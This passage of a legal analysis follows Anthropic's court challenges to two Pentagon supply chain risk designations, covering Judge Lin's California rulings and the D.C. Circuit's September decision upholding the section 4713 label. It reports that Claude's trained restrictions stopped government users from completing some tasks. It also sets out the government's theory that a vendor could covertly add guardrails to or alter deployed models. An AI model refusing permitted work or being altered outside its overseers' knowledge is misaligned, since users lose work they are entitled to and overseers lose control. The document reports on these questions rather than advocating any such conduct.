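The 180-day order implemented the phase-out that Hegseth had announced on February 27. Anthropic argued that the Department could not treat the risk as too urgent for thirty days' notice while accepting the same risk for 180 days.

The military had good reason to replace Claude slowly during the war with Iran, so the delay does not prove that officials thought it was safe. The delay is harder to reconcile with the urgency exception. Claude would have stayed in use during a thirty-day notice period anyway, so the Department needed to explain what harm the extra month would have done. It could have argued that contractors would spend the month building Claude into new systems, which would then be expensive to change, but Hegseth's determination gave no such explanation. Thirty days would also have let Anthropic explain how deployed models work before Hegseth decided,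 and Michael might have dropped the claim about shutting Claude off a few weeks sooner than he did.

### Amodei's statement and the request for reconsideration

Amodei responded on March 5 that the action was not "legally sound" and that Anthropic had no choice but to challenge it in court, O'Brien and Toropin report. He said the notice applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. He described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive and said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of combat. He also apologized for his memo about OpenAI's deal, in which he had suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise".

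Amodei was right that contractors could keep using Claude in unrelated business, and Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion about their company's non-defense projects. But Amodei's statement concerned the designation under section 3252, according to Bizz Buzz's *US designates Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The section 4713 notice covered much more technology. Government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit on March 19 that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". This restriction could include coding tools, so the second designation was probably broader than Amodei described.

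Anthropic also asked the Department to reconsider. It submitted its response after receiving the supporting documents on March 19, and the Department rejected the request on June 3, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). The request was unlikely to succeed because it went to the same Secretary who had written on February 27 that his decision was final.

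By then the D.C. Circuit had already heard oral argument, on May 19, and had asked both sides for additional briefs by June 4, the day after the refusal. In its brief, the government cited the refusal as a reason for the judges to decide the case instead of dismissing it as premature. The court later reasoned that because Anthropic had now made its objections and been refused, it could no longer show that the lack of earlier notice had harmed it. Anthropic filed a second petition, which the D.C. Circuit joined to the first on June 24.

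## The California case: the section 3252 designation struck down

Anthropic filed its California lawsuit on March 9, 2026, six days after Hegseth signed the two designations. Judge Rita Lin heard the case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (No. 3:26-cv-01996). Anthropic sued the Department, Hegseth, sixteen other agencies and the Executive Office of the President. It challenged Trump's directive to all agencies, Hegseth's February 27 announcement and the section 3252 designation, arguing that the government had used all three to punish it for speaking out.

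Lin wrote in March that the Department may choose whichever AI product it likes, and Anthropic agreed. She had to decide whether the government broke the law by going further than that. The case did not require her to rule on whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons, or on who should make that judgment.

### What "likely" meant in March and what changed in August

In the first of her two rulings, on March 26, Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that preserves the status quo while a case continues. Anthropic had to show that it would probably win and would probably suffer harm that money could not later repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored an order. A judge makes these predictions quickly and from incomplete evidence. In this case, the government first produced Michael's memorandum on March 17, Anthropic answered it on March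 20, and Michael filed another declaration on March 24, the day of the hearing.

On August 27 Lin granted summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial. A judge may grant it only if no important fact is genuinely in dispute and the law favors one side. Both sides had asked for it, and Parloff reports that they agreed the case was ready for a final decision on the written record. For claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the judge mainly asks whether the agency's own record supports its decision.

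| Claim | March 26 | August 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Anthropic likely to win | Anthropic won |
| Due process | Anthropic likely to win | Anthropic won |
| Section 3252's definition of risk | Probably not met | Not met |
| Section 3252's procedure | Probably breached | Breached |
| Arbitrary action | Anthropic likely to win | Anthropic won |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Probably beyond his authority | Beyond his authority |
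| Other agencies' orders to stop using Claude | Not decided as a separate claim | Unlawful at eight agencies |
| Trump exceeded his constitutional powers | Not decided | Government won |

### The injunction of March 26

The March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred all seventeen agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, including through guidance to staff or contractors. It also barred the Department and Hegseth from enforcing the February 27 announcement or the section 3252 designation, and suspended the effective dates of both. The government had to report on its compliance by April 6. Anthropic had to post a bond to protect the government in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. Lin set it at $100 because the order did not require the government to buy anything.

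The agencies could still take any lawful step available to them before the two posts, including replacing Claude under the ordinary rules.

Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court to suspend it. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency suspension, and the order took effect on April 2. The next day, according to the law firm Wiley, the General Services Administration announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products to its AI platform and catalog contracts. Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, told Lin in July that most agencies had continued to work with the company. He said that two had paused contracts and that he knew of no agency that had canceled a contract since the injunction.

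The injunction did not affect the section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. The Department therefore had a separate legal basis for removing Claude from its systems while the California case continued.

### Retaliation for protected speech

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish someone for protected speech. In the federal courts of California, a plaintiff has to prove three things:

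- it engaged in protected activity;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing;
- the protected activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response.

The government can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

The government argued that the case involved a company's position on a contract, not speech. In March, Lin replied that Anthropic's public statements about the dispute were protected, but she did not decide whether private negotiations could be. In August, she held that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it explained its limits to the Department "privately and publicly". She cited a 2018 Supreme Court decision that treated union bargaining with a state as a matter of great public concern.

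The government did not dispute the second point. On the third, Lin relied mostly on what officials had written. Hegseth had tied the penalties to Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael listed Anthropic's public statements among his reasons, writing that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal, before the Department had made the required findings. She thought this timing made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

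The government's main defense was that Anthropic's refusal of the terms, not the publicity, caused everything that followed. The chronology gives this some support. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum was about the contract, not the company's public statements, and he acted when Anthropic refused. The conclusion of Michael's memorandum also puts the contract terms before the press.

Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's restrictions had applied for as long as the Department had used Claude, and during that time the government gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the negotiations became public. She also noted that Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei on March 4, after other officials had publicly punished the company. The government said that continuing to negotiate showed it did not mind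 the speech. Lin concluded instead that officials could accept Anthropic's private position but wanted to punish it for going public.

Another of Lin's reasons is weaker. In a filing before the July hearing, the government said the Department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin treated this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the terms. But the Department's fear doesn't show what Hegseth would have done on February 27 if Anthropic had agreed. In March the government's lawyers had told Lin that none of the penalties would have followed if the company had accepted.

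The burden of proof matters because the timing fits both explanations. The government had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence. It offered little evidence beyond its lawyers' assertion that the Department "still would have assessed the same risk".

### Whether a contractor has weaker speech rights

Much of the July 30 hearing was about a more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board fired a teacher for criticizing it in a newspaper. Under that test, a judge weighs the employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations. The Supreme Court extended the test to independent contractors in 1996. The government first raised *Pickering* at the March hearing, which Lin considered too late, but both sides argued it fully in the summer.

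James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer, told Lin that the *Pickering* test applied because the government had acted as a customer. Lin asked about a hypothetical drone company whose contract the government ended. According to Parloff, Harlow said the test would cover that decision, but a public warning to others not to do business with the company would be closer to regulation. Lin also asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, but Harlow would not answer yes or no. In August she cited that exchange as a sign of where the government's position could lead.

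Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply. The government had barred Anthropic from all federal work, announced a boycott by private companies and sent a warning to the rest of the industry. She considered this an exercise of sovereign power rather than management of a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* anyway, because the government had given no concrete reason to believe that the company had interfered with military operations or planned to, and the penalties extended to agencies and businesses unrelated to defense.

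Lin also thought the government's later conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Mythos. Harlow objected in July that this happened after the designation and was not in the administrative record. That is a reasonable objection to the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a judge deciding a constitutional claim can consider later conduct as evidence of motive.

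A 2026 Ninth Circuit case brought by a federal employees' union was more helpful to the government. The court found that hostile remarks in talking points accompanying an executive order were not enough to prove retaliation. It also found that the order had a legitimate basis in national security and that the president would have issued it anyway. Lin distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the challenged measures themselves and she found no legitimate security reason for measures so broad.

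The judge granted Anthropic judgment on its retaliation claim against every defendant except four that had taken no part: the National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President. A month later, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim in the Washington case.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. A judge first asks whether the plaintiff has a protected interest. If so, the judge weighs how important that interest is, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that more safeguards would prevent, and how much the government needs to act as it did.

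Damage to reputation alone does not usually count as a loss of liberty. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government must also have taken away something the plaintiff has a legal right to. Lin found that the label stigmatized Anthropic by marking it as a potential enemy of the United States, and that the company lost its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as others. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's nine-day-old decision about the Chinese sensor maker Hesai.

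The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, because its revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this growth little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. That explanation is incomplete, since the section 4713 designation remained in force. But she did not need proof of lost sales, because she was asking whether Anthropic's good name was at stake when the government called it a national security risk.

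Anthropic knew in February that the Department disliked its contract terms, but it did not learn the factual basis for the designation until it sued. Lin thought this made a mistake likely, and that one had occurred. Michael had assumed that Anthropic could alter or shut off a deployed model, and the company could easily have corrected him.

The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court after the designation. A later hearing can be enough in an emergency, such as when advance notice would let a suspected terrorist group move its money before officials freeze it. Lin found no comparable urgency, because the Department had tested the version of Claude it was using and controlled when any new version would go into service. She held that without an emergency, the government had to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let Anthropic respond at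 least in writing.

The government also pointed out that section 3252 lets the Secretary withhold information. Lin accepted that many designations under the section could proceed without notice because the supplier is a foreign actor without due process rights, the danger is urgent, or the company does little federal business, but none of these reasons applied to Anthropic. The government also could not claim that it had needed secrecy, since it had filed the whole record on the public docket. Lin held that following the statute does not excuse the Department from giving a domestic contractor the notice the Constitution requires, but she did not strike down section 3252 itself.

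### Who counts as an "adversary"

Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive contract terms made it a supply chain risk under section 3252, which covers sabotage and similar acts by an "adversary". In its August opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that reading because the statute is "directed at covert acts or hacks", which do not include a supplier openly stating its restrictions. Judge Lin found support in the 2010 Senate report on the original law, which described the danger as "counterfeit or malicious code" and other defects that suppliers introduce.

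Lin did not define "adversary". In March she assumed, without deciding, that a domestic company could be one. In August she said only that a technology supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms, even if the Department comes to distrust it. Under her reasoning, an American company might still qualify if the Department has concrete grounds to expect secret tampering.

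The government made a better argument than Michael's, which was that Anthropic's behavior showed it might turn to sabotage later, even if its contract terms were not themselves sabotage. Harlow told Lin that the Department can take a rifle apart to inspect it but cannot do the same with an advanced AI model. Each new version therefore gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail without telling anyone. Such a guardrail would be covert, so this theory fits Lin's reading of the statute.

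Lin found that the Department lacked evidence for its distrust of Anthropic. Harlow agreed that the Department needed specific facts to justify that distrust. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the terms, the disclosure of the negotiations, Amodei's hostile internal memo and an executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation. When Lin asked what the executive had said, Harlow replied that the details were not suitable for the public record. Anthropic had taken no action after the question, and Lin found no reason to infer from it a plan to poison a model. Amodei had told the Department before February 27 that he did not object to that use of Claude. The difficulty of inspecting AI models applies to Anthropic's competitors as well.

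The government argued that the court should defer to the Department's expertise in predicting supply chain risks. Lin answered that even under the greatest deference, the Department needs some articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. The statute allows an exclusion only when it is "necessary" to protect national security. If a loss of trust were enough, a Secretary could exclude any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

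The judge's answer on subcontractors is less convincing. The government argued that ordinary contracting powers would not keep Anthropic out of other companies' products, and she cited a regulation that limits subcontracts with excluded firms. But that regulation mainly concerns firms that the government has suspended, debarred or proposed for debarment, and it had not taken any of these steps against Anthropic through the usual procedure. The regulation also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. The Department might therefore have needed a power over subcontractors, though it did not explain that need at the time.

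### The steps the Department skipped

Lin also held that the Department had violated the procedure in section 3252. This separate reason to reject the designation would still apply if a higher court took a broader view of who can be an adversary.

Neither the record nor the letters to Congress discussed less intrusive measures, so Lin concluded that Hegseth had repeated the statutory phrase without making a reasoned determination. She also held that the Department had broken its own regulation by relying on Michael's risk assessment instead of one from the intelligence under secretary. Michael's office had taken over this work, but he had not said that the Department amended the regulation when that happened.

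The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his course of action and Congress had not asked for more information. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the outcome. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more, and that nobody could know what members of Congress would have done if he had given them the information the law required. By stressing that nothing would have changed Hegseth's mind, the government's lawyers also made it easier to believe that he had decided before seeing any evidence.

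### Arbitrary action and pretext

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." An agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for putting a citizenship question on the census and added that an agency must give its genuine reason. Lin found that the Department's reasons were implausible and appeared to be a pretext.

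She pointed first to the speed of the process, which took two business days from Hegseth's order to the signed designation. The government argued that an official may begin with a preference, citing a 2022 Supreme Court decision about immigration policy. But in that case, the agency had spent about six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied.

The government had also changed its explanation during the lawsuit, from interference in the middle of an operation to the risk of a harmful future version. Its lawyers also cited Amodei's internal memo about OpenAI, but the press report of that memo was dated March 4, the day after the designation, and Lin found no sign that the Department had known about the memo earlier.

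Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally consider only the record the agency compiled. Lin made an exception for Michael's March 4 email telling Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, because courts may look beyond that record when there is evidence of bad faith. She also admitted a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, on how the Department tests and runs Claude. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent it to the Department instead, but the company did not learn the reasons for the designation until after it sued. Lin wrote that she would have reached the same result without either document, which should make her ruling harder to overturn on this point.

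### The two posts and the claim that failed

A court can review a federal agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if the action is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. The government said Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was not final because he plainly lacked the authority to impose it. Lin replied that this argument would let an agency escape review whenever it exceeded its powers, which is the kind of conduct such review is meant to address. Since the government offered no legal basis for the ban, she ruled it unlawful. In March she had also treated Hegseth's order to prepare a designation as a final action, but in August she left that question open because the designation was unlawful either way.

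Trump was not a defendant, so Lin reviewed his directive through the agencies that carried it out. She held that it was retaliatory and that Anthropic had received no notice or hearing. At the July hearing, she told Harlow that she saw nothing in the record from February 27 or earlier about whether Anthropic posed a threat. Harlow asked her to judge the president's post on its face.

Anthropic also sued under section 558 of title 5, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. The government described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin disagreed where an agency had made a final decision to stop using Claude. She ruled against the Department, the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing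 Finance Agency. Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission won on this claim because she could not tell whether their steps were final, but they lost on retaliation and due process.

Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers was the only one that failed against every defendant. Anthropic relied on the 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and argued that no statute or constitutional power allowed Trump's directive. But the Supreme Court has since held that a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Anthropic had mentioned procurement laws and Congress's control over spending only in passing, which Lin found too little to show that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he has over how agencies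 operate. She did not hold that he had the power to issue the directive. The loss made little practical difference because Anthropic defeated the same directive on other grounds.

### The relief granted in August

Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Lin issued the ruling on a Thursday night. She decided that Anthropic should get everything it had asked for: a declaration that the government's actions were unlawful, an order canceling the designation and Hegseth's announcement, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact wording to a separate order. The injunction would not cover the Federal Housing Finance Agency's role in running the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

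The government wanted Lin to return the designation to the Department for correction while leaving it in force. Courts sometimes allow this when an agency has made only procedural mistakes, as the D.C. Circuit did for Hesai. Harlow had said in July that the Department would probably fix any defects and reach the same decision. Lin refused because Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition, and correcting the procedure could not change that. The government had also failed to identify any harm from five months under the March injunction.

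The government also argued that canceling the designation would make an injunction unnecessary. Lin answered that cancellation would not stop agencies from resuming Trump's directive or retaliating in some other way. The unrebutted evidence was that Anthropic would lose 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue if the measures returned. Lin refused the government's request to delay the injunction for a week, although she had granted the same request in March.

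The Department could still stop buying Claude and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that the Department could also choose a different AI vendor. Lin's reasoning suggests that the Department could use section 3252 against Anthropic again if it found real evidence of planned sabotage and followed the required steps. A fuller explanation of the same facts would not be enough.

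### The Ninth Circuit appeal

The Justice Department appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported. The court docketed the appeal as No. 26-2011 and set the government's brief due April 30 and Anthropic's due May 28. Both sides then asked the court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the Washington case.

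The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, but Anthropic's October request for a rehearing kept that case open. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, which could rule differently on the First Amendment claim even though the government gave largely the same reasons for both designations.

The paused appeal has also lost much of its importance. The March injunction was to last only until the case was finally resolved, and the Ninth Circuit would have reviewed Lin's prediction of who was likely to win. To overturn the August judgment, the government would have to appeal separately and show that she was wrong about the law or that a real factual dispute should have gone to trial.

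## The Washington case: the section 4713 designation upheld

Anthropic's challenge to the section 4713 designation, No. 26-1049, began in the D.C. Circuit, where all such challenges must start. No trial judge had made findings of fact, so the three appeals judges relied on the Department's papers and written evidence from both sides. President Trump had appointed two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, and President George H. W. Bush had appointed the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

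### The April 8 refusal of a stay

On March 11, Anthropic asked the court for a stay, an order suspending the designation until the judges decided the case. The judges refused on April 8, less than two weeks after Judge Lin blocked the section 3252 designation in California.

Judges deciding on a stay ask whether the applicant has made a "strong showing" that it will probably win, and whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. They also consider the harm to the other side and the public interest, which count as one question when the other side is the government. Lin had predicted that Anthropic would win. The D.C. Circuit called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found almost no precedent on them, and decided the request by comparing the harms, without predicting who would win.

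The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government if it later won. But they considered the harm mainly financial. Anthropic had also complained of losing its right to a hearing and of continuing punishment for its speech. The judges answered that a hearing was valuable to the company only as a way to keep contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the designation was deterring it from speaking. They were also unsure how large the losses were. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He had told employees that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes" and that it had climbed to second place in the app store.

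The judges wrote that a stay would force the military to "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war. They cited Hegseth's January demand for models without usage limits, the Department's reliance on Anthropic for updates, and the quarrel over past uses of Claude. They also mentioned that Amodei had called some of the Department's statements "just straight up lies". In their view, a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" did not justify having judges manage how the Department obtains AI in wartime.

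This comparison depends on what a stay would have done. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* agreed that forcing the government to use Claude would be a serious imposition, but questioned whether Anthropic's request would have had that effect. Lin's injunction had left the Department free to switch to another supplier by ordinary means, and a stay could have done the same. The judges' point about contractors was stronger, because suspending the designation would have made it harder for the Department to keep Claude out of products that other companies were building for it.

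The Justice Department had also argued that the court had no power to grant a stay, because the statute on judicial review does not mention one. The judges did not need to decide that.

They did agree to hear the case quickly, and told both sides to answer three questions:

- whether the court had jurisdiction over the petition;
- whether the government had taken any specific covered procurement action against Anthropic;
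- whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates.

The first two questions could have blocked Anthropic's challenge. Congress allowed suppliers to contest "covered procurement actions", and Hegseth's determination might have counted only as permission to take such actions later. In that case, no court could yet have reviewed the designation, because the same statute bars review in any other court. The court ruled on the merits in September, so the judges must have concluded that they had jurisdiction.

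The law firm Jones Walker noticed that the third question concerned the factual premise Lin had relied on most, that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit's question was broader because it also covered updates and the period before delivery. The majority later based its ruling on that broader ground.

### Friend-of-the-court briefs

Outside groups filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Those listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion include former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, a group of Catholic moral theologians and several technology trade associations. Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticized the February 27 announcement in Lawfare, filed his own brief. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed in support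 of Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

The only brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The court later adopted a view of the statute similar to the institute's, that a vendor can create a risk without intending sabotage. The more numerous briefs supporting Anthropic did not sway the two judges it needed, but they show that concern about the designation extended well beyond the AI industry.

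### The May 19 argument and the second petition

Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, and Sharon Swingle, for the government, each had fifteen minutes to argue on May 19. Reporters came away with different impressions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described Katsas and Rao pressing Dunbar on whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the panel would probably rule that the Pentagon had exceeded its authority. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, wrote that the judges scrutinized both sides. The phrase "spectacular overreach" was Henderson's description of the Department's actions. The court ultimately upheld the designation, as Bloomberg Government's report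 had suggested it would.

Two days later the judges asked for more briefs. While the two sides were writing them, Hegseth's department refused in June to reconsider the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, against that refusal. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) calls the petition "protective". Lawyers file a protective petition as a backup, in this case in the event that the court ruled that the first petition had come too early or did not cover the refusal.

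When the court joined the two cases, it also ordered another round of briefs, which lasted until early August. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, Henderson would not have ordered the extra briefs.

### Why "manipulate" needs no bad motive

On September 25, the court denied both petitions, two to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The main dispute was over section 4713's definition of supply chain risk, particularly the catch-all phrase "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the phrase covers only hostile acts, while the government argued that it covers any supplier that controls what its product will do.

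Katsas agreed with the government, relying on dictionary meanings that involve neither a motive nor secrecy. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic.

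Under those meanings, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design so as to deny one of its functions, because it trains Claude in a way that leads it to decline some tasks users give it. Since Anthropic will continue to do this, there is a risk of further manipulation. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

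Besides the change from "adversary" to "any person", other wording in the statute supports this reading. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, and the word would be unnecessary if every item already required malice. Another item, "extract data", describes something a company can do without ill will, as many do when they collect usage statistics. The reading also has practical support, because a soldier whose software refuses a command is in the same danger whether or not the vendor meant harm.

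But the dictionary meanings are so broad that nearly every supplier of information technology to the government poses a "supply chain risk" in the statutory sense. Every software developer arranges and controls its product, and a program that asks for a password declines to allow access to people without one. The definition therefore no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and the Secretary has to do that through the other findings, on necessity and on less intrusive measures.

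### The evidence of risk

Because motive was irrelevant, the government no longer needed to show that Anthropic might sabotage anything and could rely largely on the company's own account of how it builds Claude. Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the statute covers. Ruling a month earlier in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin had called the record behind the government's actions "slim."

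Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, on occasions when those restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks, and on the dispute about the Maduro raid. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas noted that press reports Anthropic itself had put into the record described the company raising concerns with Palantir about the operation.

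Those reports are weak proof, given Anthropic's denial, but the majority did not have to decide who was telling the truth. Under section 1327, judges ask whether the record contains substantial evidence for the official's conclusion, which can be less evidence than they would need to reach that conclusion themselves. The majority also gave the Department "more deference" because the decision involved "assessments of national security".

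Anthropic's main factual defense was that it has no way to reach a model running on a classified network. The majority did not need to reject that claim, because Anthropic still shapes each new version and the Department will need new versions. The court accepted the risk that the next model might come with limits the Department did not want, rather than the risk Michael originally raised, which was interference in the middle of an operation.

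### Less intrusive measures

Hegseth also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted that he had chosen a "clean break" to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

The papers from early March do not show that Hegseth reasoned this way, and courts normally uphold an agency's decision only for reasons the agency gave at the time.

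The majority's reasoning could also make the requirement easy to satisfy. A complete ban is always quicker and simpler than studying which uses are dangerous. If convenience is enough to make narrower measures unavailable, a Secretary could make the same finding about any product that many contractors use. The government can answer that the statute says "reasonably available" and that time matters more when the country is at war.

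### Late notice as a harmless error

In April, the judges listed the meaning of "urgent national security interest" among the case's difficult questions. In September, the majority did not have to define the phrase, because it held that any mistake in skipping the thirty days' notice had done no harm.

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" when it asked for reconsideration, so it could not show that an earlier chance to object would have helped.

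Such a rule makes sense because sending a case back just so that an official can hold a hearing and repeat the same decision wastes time. But the later hearing here was a poor test of what an earlier one would have achieved. By March 19 the designation was public and the Department had ordered Claude's removal. Reversing the decision then would have meant admitting a public mistake, which is harder than choosing differently before a decision is made.

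The ruling also weakens the notice requirement in future cases. An agency head could claim urgency without explaining it, exclude the supplier, hear its objections afterward and reject them. If the rejection proves that the supplier lost nothing by not getting notice, no supplier in that position could enforce its right to thirty days' notice. The majority's rule would still help a supplier whose later objections the agency never considered.

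### Due process

The majority rejected Anthropic's Fifth Amendment claim for a related reason, holding that the Department's need to move quickly allowed it to give notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion instead of before. Katsas wrote that the Department had "promptly notified" the company of the decision and its rationale, and had then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

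Anthropic waited fifteen days after the notice for the reasons, so "promptly" overstates the speed. The 180-day phase-out is also hard to reconcile with the need for speed.

### Refusing a contract term

Katsas applied much the same legal test to Anthropic's First Amendment claim as in California. He held that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the exclusion was plainly adverse, but he found "no causal connection between the two." Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reprints the passage.

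His main evidence was the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet during 2024 and 2025 the Department gave it a share in a set of large AI contracts and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026, Amodei published a long article calling for safeguards on democracies' use of AI-powered weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted against the company only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term.

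Anthropic pointed to Hegseth's February 27 post, which complained about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas replied that such language "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive action" and that most of the post was about the contract. In it, Hegseth had demanded unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose and called the company's behavior a lesson in how not to do business with the Pentagon.

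The strongest fact on the government's side is still Hegseth's ultimatum, which came two days before Amodei published his refusal.

The earlier chronology proves less than Katsas took from it. Amodei's article and the company's years of advocacy were about AI policy in general, but by late February Anthropic was publicly criticizing the Department during a negotiation. An official can tolerate general policy advocacy for years and still retaliate against criticism of the Department. Amodei's February 26 statement was also both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing of what followed cannot establish which of the two provoked it.

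What officials wrote about their reasons would be better evidence. Lin relied on one example, Michael's complaint about Anthropic's conduct in the press. In the passage that Volokh reprints, Katsas discusses Hegseth's post but not that complaint. Given the complaint, his conclusion that there was "no causal connection" goes further than the evidence supports. Katsas could have reached the same result by finding that the Department would have excluded Anthropic for the refusal alone.

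This part of the opinion is also in some tension with the part on "manipulate". Katsas found the statutory risk mainly in the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, but he attributed the exclusion to a contract term, and signing a contract does not retrain a model. The government can reply that if Anthropic had agreed to all lawful uses, it would have had to deliver a model that performs them, so its refusal showed what later versions of Claude would be like.

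### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have set the designation aside because the statute did not authorize it. She therefore did not need to reach the First Amendment question.

She started from the same list of verbs as Katsas but drew the opposite conclusion. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe attacks, and in her view the general phrase that follows, "or otherwise manipulate", should be read in light of them to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". "Manipulate" can have that sense in ordinary English, as when someone manipulates an election.

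Henderson's reading has an advantage over the majority's because it does not make the earlier words redundant. If "manipulate" means any kind of control, it already includes sabotage and the malicious addition of unwanted functions, and Congress had no need to mention either. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2024, when it held that a ban on anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding had to be read in light of the narrower list before it. But the word "maliciously" is a problem for Henderson's reading, because if the whole list implies deceit, it is odd that Congress specified ill will for one item.

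Henderson also relied on the legislative history (the committee reports and other documents Congress produced while writing the law) and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat, but concedes that such history does not settle a case. The foreign vendors named in the Senate report show what prompted Congress to act, but legislators often write a law more broadly than the problem that prompted it. Still, it would be surprising if Congress had created a power over every supplier that limits its own product and nobody had remarked on it.

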